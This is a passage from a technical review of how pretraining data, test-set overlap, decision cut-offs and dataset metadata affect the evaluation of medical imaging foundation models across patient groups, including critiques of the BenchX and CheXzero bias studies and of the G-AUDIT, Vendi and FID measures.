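Network design also matters. Harsy and colleagues pretrained two networks on the same scans: a convolutional network, which builds up features from small neighbourhoods, and a transformer, which compares patches across the whole scan. The convolutional network was best at segmentation and the transformer at classification, retrieval and report writing. For classification, the convolutional network did worse with pretraining than when trained from scratch. Because the pretraining data was the same, nobody could have predicted the difference between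 the networks from a description of the data alone.

The 23-model benchmark by Tang and colleagues covers segmentation, classification and the prediction of quantities such as age. No model ranked in the top three on all 14 tasks, and seven different models won the nine segmentation tasks. One of the seven came first for multiple sclerosis lesions but 21st for brain arteries. A network with no pretraining came second for estimating age, ahead of all seven versions of the same network pretrained on the full OpenMind collection. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, but probably not enough to explain a drop from first to 21st.

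Developers should therefore report the range of tasks separately from the range of scans. For example, Ghamizi, Kanli and colleagues (2025), in *The Data Behind the Model*, reviewed 86 brain imaging foundation models and found that most of the research concerned a few tasks, mainly classifying and outlining tumours. This research neglected common conditions such as ADHD and early Parkinson's disease, and relied heavily on structural MRI and a few popular datasets. Yet the same team catalogued 151 brain imaging datasets with more than 541,000 scans, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the narrow focus.

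A long list of tasks can also be less varied than it seems. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) notes that many of the classification tasks used to test MRI foundation models involve identifying the scan's settings or the part of the body. A model can do this correctly for a T2-weighted image of a knee and still miss a torn ligament.

### Overlap between pretraining and test data

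Overlap between training and test data can make the worse of two models look better. Suppose a model outlines livers with a Dice score of 0.95 on scans from its training data and 0.85 on new ones. If 40% of an "external" test set is copied from the training data, the measured Dice score is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.89. A second model that had seen none of the test scans and scores 0.87 on new scans would look worse.

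This can happen by accident because some public datasets contain others. *Dataset Collections* (Kirchhoff, Roy et al., 2026) traces the liver tumour dataset LiTS through several of them. LiTS is also the liver part of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon. AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG both include it, and AbdomenAtlas 1.1 includes both of those datasets. A developer who trains on AbdomenAtlas and tests on LiTS could be testing on training data without seeing LiTS in the list of sources.

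Kirchhoff and colleagues searched for duplicates among 565,000 3D images in 1,034 public datasets. They compared the images by perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays similar when an image changes slightly, and found at least 118,000 duplicate pairs involving about 65,000 images, or 12% of the total. The true figure is higher because hashing misses some copies. Duplicates also distort diversity tables, since adding up the patients in each source counts some people more than once.

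Krones pretrained one model on some of the images he later used to test it. The NIH dataset has 112,120 images, of which he used 86,524 for finetuning and 25,596 for testing. He pretrained the model on a random 100,000 of the 112,120, so at least 13,476 of those must have been test images. Its average AUC for 14 findings on the NIH test set was 0.802, slightly above the 0.797 of the model pretrained on MIMIC-CXR. On each of the three outside datasets, the MIMIC-CXR model was better, by 0.5 to 1.6 AUC points.

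The NIH model's small lead on NIH data could come from pretraining on the test images themselves, or just from pretraining on other NIH scans. The lead did not carry over to data from other hospitals. Pretraining here used only the images, without their labels. If a model has also trained on the test cases' diagnoses or outlines, its test scores could be inflated much more.

Developers can remove overlap with test data before they pretrain. Harsy and colleagues used hashes to find and discard 88,477 scans that also appeared in their test datasets or other known benchmarks. These scans were only about 3% of those they had collected, but they could have affected a large share of the tests.

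### What a finetuner needs to know

Someone who finetunes a model for a hospital usually can't change its pretraining data, but can use a description of that data to choose a model and plan how to test it. The most useful details to report would be the types of scan, the patients' ages, and the name and version of every source dataset, including datasets inside other collections. For retinal images, there is stronger evidence for reporting age than for reporting sex or ethnicity. Zhou and colleagues caution that this ranking may differ in radiology, where nobody has yet repeated their experiments.

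Slice thickness and voxel shape also matter. On a set of pancreas CT scans with voxels much longer in one direction than the others, Harsy and colleagues' fixed network scored a Dice of 56.5 without pretraining and 61.8 with it. Adapting the network's design to the scans gave 63.7 without pretraining and 67.0 with it.

Anyone finetuning a model that was trained on reports or labels also needs to know the local reporting rules. Li and colleagues asked Chinese radiologists to reread CT scans from a Turkish dataset that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest. The radiologists would have reported the hernia in only 33.9% of these scans under their own hospital's conventions. In a separate test at a Chinese hospital, finetuning on local data raised the model's AUC from 0.705 to 0.821.

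Much of this information is often missing. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compares 18 public models on images from 14 sources. The model cards of MedGemma, RAD-DINO and TorchXRayVision name one of these sources, MIMIC-CXR, as pretraining data. No card names any of the other 13, though the models may still have trained on them.

A finetuner can still check for some kinds of overlap. Kirchhoff and colleagues have put their hashes on a website where researchers can check their own scans for matches. A match means that a test scan is also in a public dataset, so it may have been in the pretraining data. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the scan wasn't in the pretraining data. It is safer to test on scans that the hospital has never shared, ideally ones made after the model's release.

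Training the same network from scratch on the finetuning data also gives a useful baseline. Huang and colleagues compared four brain MRI foundation models with a conventional network trained from scratch for each task, and only their own model beat it on average. If the pretrained version is worse than the scratch version only for patients under 40, for example, the pretraining is a likely cause. The finetuner could then add data from younger patients or try another model, even without knowing the ages in the pretraining data.

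Trying many models takes a lot of computing time, so Tang and colleagues developed a method that ranks them from their outputs before any finetuning. Finetuning only the three top-ranked models cut computing time by 86% on seven segmentation tasks. The top three included the best model for four of nine segmentation tasks, but for none of the five tasks that required a diagnosis or another single answer per scan.

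## Tests of finished models by patient group and scan type

Hospitals can test a finished model on their own patients, though few can retrain one several times to see what data it needs. Researchers run the same kind of test on large collections of scans. Both can break the results down only by the information recorded about the patients and scans. For example, three of the best-known public chest radiograph datasets (NIH, PadChest and VinDr-CXR) give no information on race, so researchers cannot use them to compare a model's results by race.

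### Pancreatic tumours by phase, age, sex and race

In *BenchX*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that look for pancreatic tumours on CT, using a benchmark of 85,355 abdominal scans from six collections. All 12 models had been trained on the pancreatic tumour cases and 1,000 healthy controls in AbdomenAtlas 2.0, a public collection of contrast-enhanced CT scans.

Much of the information needed was in the text of radiology reports. Two language models extracted the patient's age, sex and race and the scan's contrast phase from each report. Their outputs matched for about 98% of scans, and a reviewer checked the rest. The phase is still unknown for 34.3% of scans, and race is unknown for 64.5%.

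The largest gap between groups of a reasonable size was between contrast phases in N-California, the biggest collection. The table shows the share of tumours that two of the models found there and in PanTS, a public collection from 145 institutions. The tumour counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| Collection and phase | Tumours | MedNeXt | nnU-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-California, venous | 28 | 71% | 54% |
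| N-California, no contrast | 36 | 14% | 31% |
| PanTS, venous | 108 | 69% | 65% |
| PanTS, no contrast | 13 | 92% | 100% |

MedNeXt found 20 of 28 tumours (71%, 95% Wilson interval 53% to 85%) on N-California's venous scans and 5 of 36 (14%, interval 6% to 29%) on its scans without contrast. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. For another model, Swin UNETR-S, the gap was 80 percentage points.

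In PanTS, scores are higher on the scans without contrast. Those scans include only 13 tumours, too few to show that scans without contrast are easier, but MedNeXt's interval (67% to 99%) is far above its interval for the same type of scan in N-California. Something besides contrast must differ between the collections. N-California's patients scanned without contrast may be sicker, because doctors often avoid contrast in people with poor kidney function. They may also have smaller tumours, or have been scanned for reasons unrelated to the pancreas. Some PanTS scans may also resemble or duplicate the public training data, although Chen and colleagues state that they kept the benchmark out of training.

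The paper's table for E-Coast, an American collection, shows that no model's sensitivity differed by more than 10 points between the phases, and four of the 12 models had higher sensitivity on arterial scans. The table doesn't support the paper's statement that arterial scans lowered sensitivity by roughly 15 to 30 points.

Age clearly affected nnU-Net's tumour detection on E-Coast. The model found 52% of about 96 tumours in patients aged 21 to 40 and 86% of about 162 in those over 80. In PanTS, however, it found 72% in patients aged 41 to 60 and only 30% in those aged 61 to 80, with about 20 tumours in each group.

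The F1 scores that Chen and colleagues emphasise make the age gap on E-Coast look bigger than it is. F1 depends on how many healthy patients are in the group, because false alarms come from their scans. The over-80 group had 162 scans with tumours and apparently only two without, while the 21-to-40 group had 96 with and about 391 without. A model that flagged 80% of the scans with tumours and cleared 80% of those without in both groups would have an F1 of 0.89 in the older group and 0.61 in the younger one. The same problem affects F1 comparisons between whole collections.

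Sex made little difference for most models on E-Coast. MedNeXt found 52.6% of tumours in women and 53.6% in men.

The most striking results are for race, but they are also the least reliable. On Merlin, a collection from Stanford, eight of the 12 models had a sensitivity of zero in Black patients, and Chen and colleagues conclude that racial disparities are "severe and systemic". But the percentages imply that this group had only two tumours, so a model's sensitivity could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Missing both tumours is compatible with a true sensitivity as high as 66%. The Pacific Islander group had one tumour. On E-Coast, which had about 20 tumours in Black patients, MedNeXt found 55% of them, compared with 43% in White patients.

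A benchmark of 85,355 scans can therefore end up with two cases in the group that attracts the most attention.

### A chest radiograph model and three radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison with humans, which most subgroup tests lack. The study tested CheXzero, a vision-language model trained on MIMIC-CXR images and their reports. To diagnose pneumonia, CheXzero compares an image with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and picks the closer match.

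On 666 radiographs from CheXpert, the model had an AUC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for a widened central chest. It did at least as well as the three radiologists. But for all three findings, the gaps in miss rates between women and men, old and young, and Black and White patients were larger for the model than for the radiologists. Some of the largest gaps were between Black women and White men.

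This is a reason to worry, but dividing 666 images by race, sex and disease leaves few in each group. If the test set has the same racial mix as CheXpert as a whole, about 36 of the images show Black patients. Yang and colleagues report p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which are hard to believe from so few people. These values probably come from treating 1,000 random resamples of the same images as new data.

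The comparison may also make the radiologists look better than they are. Yang and colleagues averaged the results of the three readers, so opposite gaps for two of them could partly cancel out. Radiologists also supplied the reference answers, so a mistake that most radiologists make would not be counted as a mistake.

Tests on larger datasets avoid the problem of small samples. On 357,167 MIMIC-CXR images, the model wrongly called sick patients healthy about 20 percentage points more often in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80, with more than 25,000 images in each group. But many of these images must have been in the model's training data. On a Spanish set of 39,053 radiographs hand-labelled by doctors, the researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. Miss rates differed by more than 5 points between women and men for 31 of these findings, and by more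 than 20 points between the youngest adults and the over-80s for 45.

The model tended to seldom call healthy patients ill in the same groups where it too often called ill patients healthy. If it were simply worse at reading one group's images, it would probably make more errors of both kinds in that group.

### Equal AUC and unequal miss rates

One explanation is the cut-off. Yang and colleagues used a single cut-off for each finding, chosen to give the best sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) across everyone. Suppose a model scores ten patients in each of two groups from 0 to 100, and the hospital treats a score of 55 or more as positive:

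| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of diseased patients | 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 | 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 |
| Scores of healthy patients | 65, 45, 35, 25, 20 | 45, 25, 15, 5, 0 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Diseased patients missed | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False alarms | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Every score in group B is 20 points below the matching score in group A. The model ranks patients equally well in both groups, since a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one in 23 of 25 pairs in each. But it misses 20% of diseased patients in group A and 60% in group B. A cut-off of 35 for group B would give the same errors as in group A, without retraining the model.

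Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this is typical, using 702,206 images from ten datasets of chest radiographs, skin photographs and retinal images. As in their pretraining experiment, they trained a simple classifier for each finding, this time on the output of 13 public networks, which gave 133 classifiers. Each classifier used the same cut-off for all patients, set to detect 80% of the positive validation images.

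Race was available for chest radiographs at two hospitals, which the researchers analysed separately:

| Race differences among 117 classifiers | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Significant in AUC | 0 | 0 |
| Significant in sensitivity | 0 | 0 |
| Significant in false positive rate | 107 | 54 |
| Median gap in false positive rate | 12 points | 6 points |

Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the typical classifier detected 70% of findings in White patients and 50% in Hispanic patients. It also raised false alarms on 28% of White patients' clear images and 13% of Hispanic patients'. As in the example, both differences would be expected if Hispanic patients' scores were lower overall. In MIMIC-CXR, the racial group with the fewest false alarms also had the most missed findings for 60 of the 117 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected by chance. The pattern was weaker in CheXpert,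 where it held for 48 classifiers, compared with 39 expected by chance.

Sample size may explain part of the contrast between the AUC and false positive results. Images without a given finding usually far outnumber images with it, so researchers can measure a false positive rate much more precisely than a sensitivity or an AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, the typical racial gap in AUC was 0.060, but a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, so a real difference in ranking could have gone undetected. The evidence for equal ranking is better in CheXpert, where the typical gap of 0.034 was almost exactly what chance would produce.

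The datasets record sex, although the paper's title refers to gender. AUC differed significantly between the sexes in only one of five datasets, PadChest, and mostly for an enlarged heart, which the classifiers detected better in women. False positives differed significantly between the sexes for many classifiers in four of the five datasets.

Within hospitals, AUC differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers, so moving the cut-off wouldn't be enough to make these classifiers perform equally well at all ages. For some age groups, either the classifiers are worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones or the images are harder to classify.

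### Numbers to publish for each group

Developers should report both the AUC and the miss rate for each group. Readers who see only the AUC could overlook a threefold difference in miss rates, as in the example, and if they see only miss rates, they could think that the model needs retraining when a different cut-off would be enough. Developers should also report the cut-off, how they chose it, the false positive rate at that cut-off, and the number of patients with and without the disease, with all figures given separately for each hospital.

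Reports should count patients, not images. Lotfinia and colleagues showed why by randomly shuffling the race labels among patients, so that any racial difference was due to chance. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of their tests for false positives were still significant, compared with 5% when they accounted for which images belonged to the same patient.

*BenchX* reports "AUC" values that equal the average of sensitivity and specificity at one cut-off. These aren't AUCs in the usual sense, and they can't show whether a model ranks scans better or just uses a different cut-off. This makes one of the paper's more hopeful results hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues added synthetic tumours to MedNeXt's training data to fill gaps in age, sex and phase. On E-Coast, average sensitivity rose from 53.5% to 85.5%, with gains in every group. But false alarms among Black patients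 rose from none to roughly 18 in 184 healthy scans, and F1 fell for Black and Asian patients. Some of the gain in sensitivity may come from the model flagging tumours more readily, which a lower cut-off would also achieve.

To use a separate cut-off for each group, a hospital would have to know each patient's race and be willing to use it in a diagnosis, which many doctors and patients would object to. A cut-off based on a handful of cases would also be unreliable. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any such method. Lotter's separate cut-offs for each radiographic view do not require the patient's race.

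### Adult models used on children

The youngest age group on E-Coast, patients up to 20, had only two tumours, so *BenchX* can't show how well these models work in children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies that address this question directly, found through a search in June 2025. The tasks range from outlining the lungs to judging whether a thyroid nodule is cancer.

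AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports that the models did worse in children, particularly those under two. It also mentions a tuberculosis detector, designed for adults, that had a sensitivity as low as 19% in children. That figure comes from a separate review by Gupta and colleagues and is the worst case they cite.

The direction of the result is believable, but its size is uncertain. Laborie and colleagues had serious concerns about whether the patients in 17 of the 20 studies were representative of children in general. Several studies covered only cancer patients or only children with rare bone diseases. Two used the same 30 teenagers. Teenagers are more like adults than younger children are, so those results probably understate the problem for infants.

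*Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool for adults on a broader sample of 958 consecutive radiographs. Consecutive cases are better than selected ones because nobody can leave out the difficult images. But the children were aged 2 to 14, so even this test excludes the ages that worry reviewers most.

The number of children in the training data is often unclear. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* puts children's share of the NIH dataset below 1%, but Yang and colleagues counted 5,402 images of patients aged 0 to 18 among its 112,120, which is 4.8%. The two may have used different age cutoffs, though that is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference. Neither figure shows how many of the images are of infants.

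### Other illnesses and hidden subgroups

A hidden subgroup is one that nobody recorded and that a model handles differently from the rest. The chest-drain shortcut can create one. Suppose a test set has 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 of them with drains. If a model detects 76 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20, its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it is only 50% for the untreated patients without drains, who still need the diagnosis. Breaking the results down by age, sex and race might not reveal this, since untreated patients can be of any age, sex or race.

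Comorbidities can create hidden subgroups in the same way. Fluid around the lungs may hide a patch of pneumonia, and a model trained on patients with only one disease each may miss the pneumonia. None of the three large tests described above breaks its results down by comorbidity. Chen's team compared results by age, sex, race, phase and tumour characteristics, Yang's team by age, sex and race, and Lotfinia's team by age, sex, race and insurance.

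Chest radiograph datasets would allow at least a partial test. The 13 findings that Lotfinia and colleagues used form 78 pairs, and for each pair a tester could compare how often a model detects one finding in patients with and without the other. The labels would make this comparison less reliable, because that study counted a finding as absent if the report didn't mention it, and radiologists don't always list every old or minor problem. Some patients in the "without" group would therefore have the second finding. Linking the images to hospital records would extend the test to illnesses such as diabetes.

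The other obstacle is the small number of patients. Even the 250,000 critical-care admissions mentioned earlier were not enough when researchers grouped patients by both heart disease and age, and few imaging datasets record other illnesses for nearly that many patients.

### Inferring the cause of a gap

Chen and colleagues attribute the racial gaps in *BenchX* to an imbalance in the training data, partly because most of the top models had the same gaps. But all 12 models learned from the same scans, so they would share a weakness if Black patients were too rare in that data or if the two tumours in question happened to be small or blurred. Adding more models trained on the same data can't distinguish between these explanations.

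A test of a finished model covers only one training mix, so it can't show that the mix caused a performance gap. That requires changing the mix and checking whether the gap changes, as in the experiments that varied the proportion of women. Patient groups also differ in other ways, such as how advanced their disease is and which scanner the hospital used. Holding some of these factors constant helps, but this is possible only for factors that were recorded.

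The gap between venous and non-contrast scans in N-California may come from the training data, since the models were trained on contrast-enhanced CT. It could also arise because many pancreatic tumours are hard for anyone to see without contrast. Having radiologists read the same 36 non-contrast tumour scans, mixed with healthy ones, would show how much of the difficulty is in the images. Retraining one of the models with some of its contrast scans replaced by the same number of non-contrast scans would show how much is due to the training data.

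## Measuring diversity from images and metadata

A breakdown of results by contrast phase or race is only as accurate as the records behind it. Hospital staff fill in DICOM headers to get patients scanned rather than for research, and many fields are blank or wrong. Software can recover some missing values from the image or other header fields. Researchers have also tried to measure diversity without these records by calculating a single score for how varied the images are.

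### Errors in the records

*A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* (Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues, 2026) describes the brain scans that Scotland's health service made of adults between 2010 and 2018, comprising 417,341 MRI and 846,077 CT examinations. The body-part header field is empty in 54% of the MRI series and 41% of the CT series. The MRI series have 185,591 different protocol names and 56,624 different series descriptions. Some header fields contain several spellings of the same thing, such as "Head&Neck" and "HEAD_NECK", so counting their distinct values would make the collection look far more varied than it is.

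Filled-in fields can also be wrong. *Secondary use of radiological imaging data* reports that, at Vanderbilt, the body part is sometimes copied from an outdated protocol. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* notes that errors can also arise when staff pick a protocol made for a different body part because it suits the patient's anatomy.

In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) checked the series descriptions of 22,274 images. Only 56.5% of the descriptions gave a projection, and 2.9% of those would have labelled a lateral image as frontal.

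Errors in patient characteristics are harder to find. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* found conflicting mentions of sex in 421 patient reports in MIMIC-CXR, which has 65,379 patients. Dictation mistakes or reports filed under the wrong patient could cause these conflicts. The true error rate may be higher, because this check misses any patient whose sex is wrong in every report.

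None of these checks covers recorded race. The usual standard for race is the patient's own answer, so measuring the error rate requires asking patients again. A hospital could at least look for patients whose recorded race changes between visits. Models that predict race from radiographs can't measure the error rate, because when the model and the record disagree, either could be wrong.

### Recovering sequence, phase and view

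Camilleri and colleagues wrote rules that search the header for text such as "T2" and compare the scan's timing values with those typical of each sequence. To check the rules, five experts labelled about 700 series by eye. For sequence type, the rules found 94.1% of true cases (recall), and 98.6% of their labels were correct (precision). For the absence of contrast, recall was only 87.3%. The first series is usually taken before the contrast injection, but the description of the whole examination still mentions contrast.

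These figures probably overstate how well the rules would work on new scans, because the team revised the rules between rounds to fix disagreements with the same experts' labels. In the first round, the experts themselves couldn't identify the sequence in 12.0% of series or tell whether there was contrast in 14.7%. Seven series had identical descriptions, but two experts agreed that three were T1-weighted and four were T2-star, so no rule that used only the description could have labelled all seven correctly.

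de Almeida, Castro Verde and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic sequence identification in multicentric prostate multiparametric MRI datasets for clinical machine-learning*, trained classifiers on the headers of 31,053 prostate MRI series from 11 centres. On new examinations from the same centres, the better of their two methods had an F1 score of about 0.97 or more for every type of series. Leaving out the series description made almost no difference, which is encouraging because default de-identification deletes that field.

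The classifiers did worse at centres that had supplied no training data. F1 fell by about 0.15 more for T2-weighted images, and about 0.18 more for contrast series, than for ADC maps. A new hospital should therefore check a sample of the labels by hand.

The brightness of the blood vessels on a CT scan indicates the contrast phase. The program in *Optimizing Portal Venous Phase Acquisition Quality of Contrast-Enhanced CT in Oncology* measures this brightness in the aorta and in the portal vein, which carries blood to the liver, and sorts each scan into one of five phases. *A two-step automatic identification of contrast phases for abdominal CT images* describes a neural network that correctly identified the phase of 639 out of 645 series (99.1%) in an external test. It did worst on the early arterial phase, where it identified 58 of 61 series.

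A small error rate can greatly inflate the count for a rare contrast phase. Suppose 100 of 10,000 CT scans are arterial. Software that finds 95 of them and mislabels 1% of the other 9,900 as arterial would report 194 arterial scans, about half of them wrongly.

General-purpose chatbots can also identify scan types from images, though overall accuracy can again be misleading. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Recognizing Brain MRI Sequences*, three chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro) identified the plane correctly in 99% to 100% of 130 brain images and correctly judged whether there was contrast in 95% to 98%. Only 30 of the images had contrast, and the chatbot with 95% accuracy missed six of them, so its sensitivity was 80%.

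Software that identifies the view can learn a shortcut from the text or markers that appear on many radiographs. Selby and colleagues trained one model on the original radiographs to recognise the frontal projection, and its accuracy fell significantly when they erased the text from the test images. Models trained on images without text performed well.

Using the image and the header together may be better than using either alone. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) reports that combining them improved the classification of liver MRI series. A mismatch between the two can also reveal an error. *Metadata-Aligned 3D MRI Representations for Contrast Understanding and Quality Control* (2025) describes a model that reacts to deliberate mistakes in the header, such as a timing value a thousand times too large. Its developers have tested it only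 on brain scans and not yet on data from several sites.

Curators who fill gaps in this way should mark the values as inferred and publish the error rate for each one. STANDING Together's item 1.2b already recommends that they explain how they derived patient attributes, and the same rule would suit scan parameters.

### Attributes that a model could exploit

Accurate records also let researchers look for shortcuts before training a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) presents G-AUDIT, a tool for doing this developed at Johns Hopkins University with the FDA. G-AUDIT extends *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images, to text and tables.

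G-AUDIT separately measures the two conditions for a shortcut, a link to the diagnosis and detectability in the image. It calls the strength of the link utility:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. In the earlier example of 1,000 contrast CT scans with 500 cancers and 1,000 non-contrast scans with 50, the uncertainty about cancer is 0.85 bits. Knowing whether a scan has contrast reduces it to 0.64 bits, so the utility of contrast is about 0.21 bits. Among the contrast scans alone, the utility is zero because every scan has contrast. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for chance and for the number of categories.

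The tool measures the second condition, detectability, by training a network to predict the attribute from the image and calculating how much the predictions reveal about the true value. Where the disease affects the image, the network might predict the attribute from signs of the disease, so the tool trains separate networks on diseased and healthy cases.

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a set of 25,331 skin lesion images, with malignant or benign as the diagnosis:

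| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three attributes describe the image rather than the patient, and few curators would think to include image height in a diversity table. The team had already resized every image to the same dimensions, so the network must have predicted the original size from something else, such as the look of images from a particular camera or clinic.

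Skin colour has no utility here, so using it as a shortcut wouldn't improve a model's predictions. The model could still do badly on dark skin if the dataset had few images of it, and G-AUDIT doesn't test for that.

Utility scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much a shortcut could reduce a model's performance. They added an artificial mark to the images, linked it to the diagnosis about as strongly as the riskiest real attributes, and trained a model. They then reversed the link in the test images, which lowered the AUC by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, because the mark was perfectly detectable and few hospitals would have exactly the opposite link.

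G-AUDIT can rank only the attributes that someone has recorded. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of two skin clinics, one of which sees more cancer and often puts a ruler in its photographs. G-AUDIT could flag the ruler directly only if the metadata showed which photographs had one. A high rank doesn't prove that an attribute is a problem. A doctor would have to decide whether a model should use an attribute such as age.

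It may be safer to use several tools for detecting shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 methods and reports that three raised alarms on artificial data with no shortcut. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed the false alarms.

### The Vendi score

G-AUDIT gives a separate result for each attribute, whereas a diversity score is meant to summarize the whole dataset in one number, which would make datasets easy to compare. The Vendi score, for example, is adapted from a measure of species diversity in ecology and estimates how many distinct kinds of image a dataset contains.

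To calculate it for n images, software fills an n-by-n table with the similarity of every pair, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. It then divides every entry by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, λ. These are numbers that add up to 1 and, in simple cases, give the share of images in each group of matching images. The score is:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i · log λ_i)

An eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. For two matching pairs, the eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, so the sum gives log 2 and the score is 2. Other sets of four images work the same way:

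| Four images | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three alike, one different | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two matching pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All different | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

The Vendi score depends heavily on how the software measures similarity. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) calculated it in three ways for the same set of 86,460 chest radiographs, using samples of a tenth of the images. The score was 3.0 when they compared pixels, 28.5 when they compared the directions of edges, and 5.2 when they compared features from Inception, a network trained on everyday photographs. Readers therefore need to know which similarity measure was used to interpret a Vendi score.

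### Fréchet distances

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a dataset with a second one, called the reference set. The Inception network converts every image into a list of features, and the software calculates each set's mean, μ, and covariance, Σ, which describes how the features vary and how they vary together:

FID = ‖μ_ref − μ_eval‖² + Tr(Σ_ref + Σ_eval − 2(Σ_ref Σ_eval)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the reference has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, a dataset with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 has an FID of 1.

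FID measures the distance between a dataset and a reference set, so it can't be calculated without one. A low FID means that the two sets are alike, whether or not either is diverse. A collection of venous-phase scans of elderly men would have an FID near zero against another collection of the same kind. A hospital could still find FID useful for checking how closely a dataset resembles its own scans.

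Features learned from everyday photographs may also miss what matters in a scan. Konz and colleagues developed the Fréchet Radiomic Distance, which uses clinically meaningful image features instead. They used it to judge image-to-image translation, where, according to Sourget and colleagues, it tracked performance on medical tasks better than existing measures did.

### Diversity scores and performance in PadChest

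Sourget and colleagues tested whether diversity scores predict how well a model will perform. They used frontal images from PadChest, which come from one Spanish hospital and two makes of scanner, Philips and Imaging Dynamics. They trained networks from scratch to detect a collapsed lung, using either all the training data or only the images from one sex or one scanner. Every model faced the same test set, which contained both sexes and both scanners. The AUCs are averages over five models:

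| Training set | Images | Positive images | Vendi score (Inception) | FID | AUC | AUC on Philips test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 5.24 | 0.57 | 0.796 | 0.636 |
| Women | 42,823 | 110 | 5.19 | 2.81 | 0.762 | 0.581 |
| Men | 43,625 | 196 | 5.07 | 2.86 | 0.813 | 0.667 |
| Philips | 43,047 | 270 | 6.07 | 9.82 | 0.652 | 0.607 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 43,413 | 36 | 3.96 | 13.17 | 0.546 | 0.516 |

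The Philips set has the highest Vendi score but the second-lowest AUC. Sourget and colleagues ranked the training sets by each score and by AUC, then compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical. Apart from FID, no score calculated from images or metadata had a correlation above 0.4. The published values imply a correlation of 0.1 for the Vendi score in the table and 0.7 for FID. The score for variety of meaning in the radiology reports had the highest correlation, 0.8, but its values for the five sets were identical to two decimal places.

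Five training sets are too few to trust any of these correlations. If the rankings were random, a correlation of 0.8 or stronger in either direction would occur about 13% of the time. FID also had an advantage because it compared each training set with the test set. Training sets from only one scanner were bound to look distant from a test set from two.

Sourget and colleagues also tested the scores on altered images of handwritten digits, where they could control the variety exactly. The AUCs ranged only from 0.989 to 0.994, so there was little variation in performance for the scores to predict.

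AUC fell from 0.796 with all the data to 0.652 with Philips images alone. Most of this drop could be because the model trained on all the data used the scanner as a shortcut, rather than because a second scanner helps. In the full training set, 0.63% of the Philips images show a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% of the Imaging Dynamics images. In the test set, 74 of the 77 positive images are from Philips, so a model that could only recognise the scanner would have an AUC of about 0.73.

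This shortcut does not help when all the test images come from one scanner. On Philips test images, the model trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.636, only slightly above the 0.607 of the model trained on Philips images alone. On Imaging Dynamics images, the model trained on all the data had an AUC of 0.525, while the Philips model had 0.666 despite never having trained on images from that scanner. Only three of the Imaging Dynamics test images were positive, so moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by about 0.33.

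Sourget and colleagues found better evidence by tracking, during training, the probability each model gave to the correct answer for every test image. The three positive Imaging Dynamics images stood out as the most likely to be classified as healthy when the model was trained on all the data, but not when it was trained on Philips data alone. The healthy images, which numbered in the thousands for each scanner, also separated clearly by scanner.

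So the training set with the best FID contains a strong shortcut, and a model that uses this shortcut also gets a higher AUC on the mixed test set. Some of the agreement between FID and AUC may therefore come from the shortcut rather than from recognising collapsed lungs.

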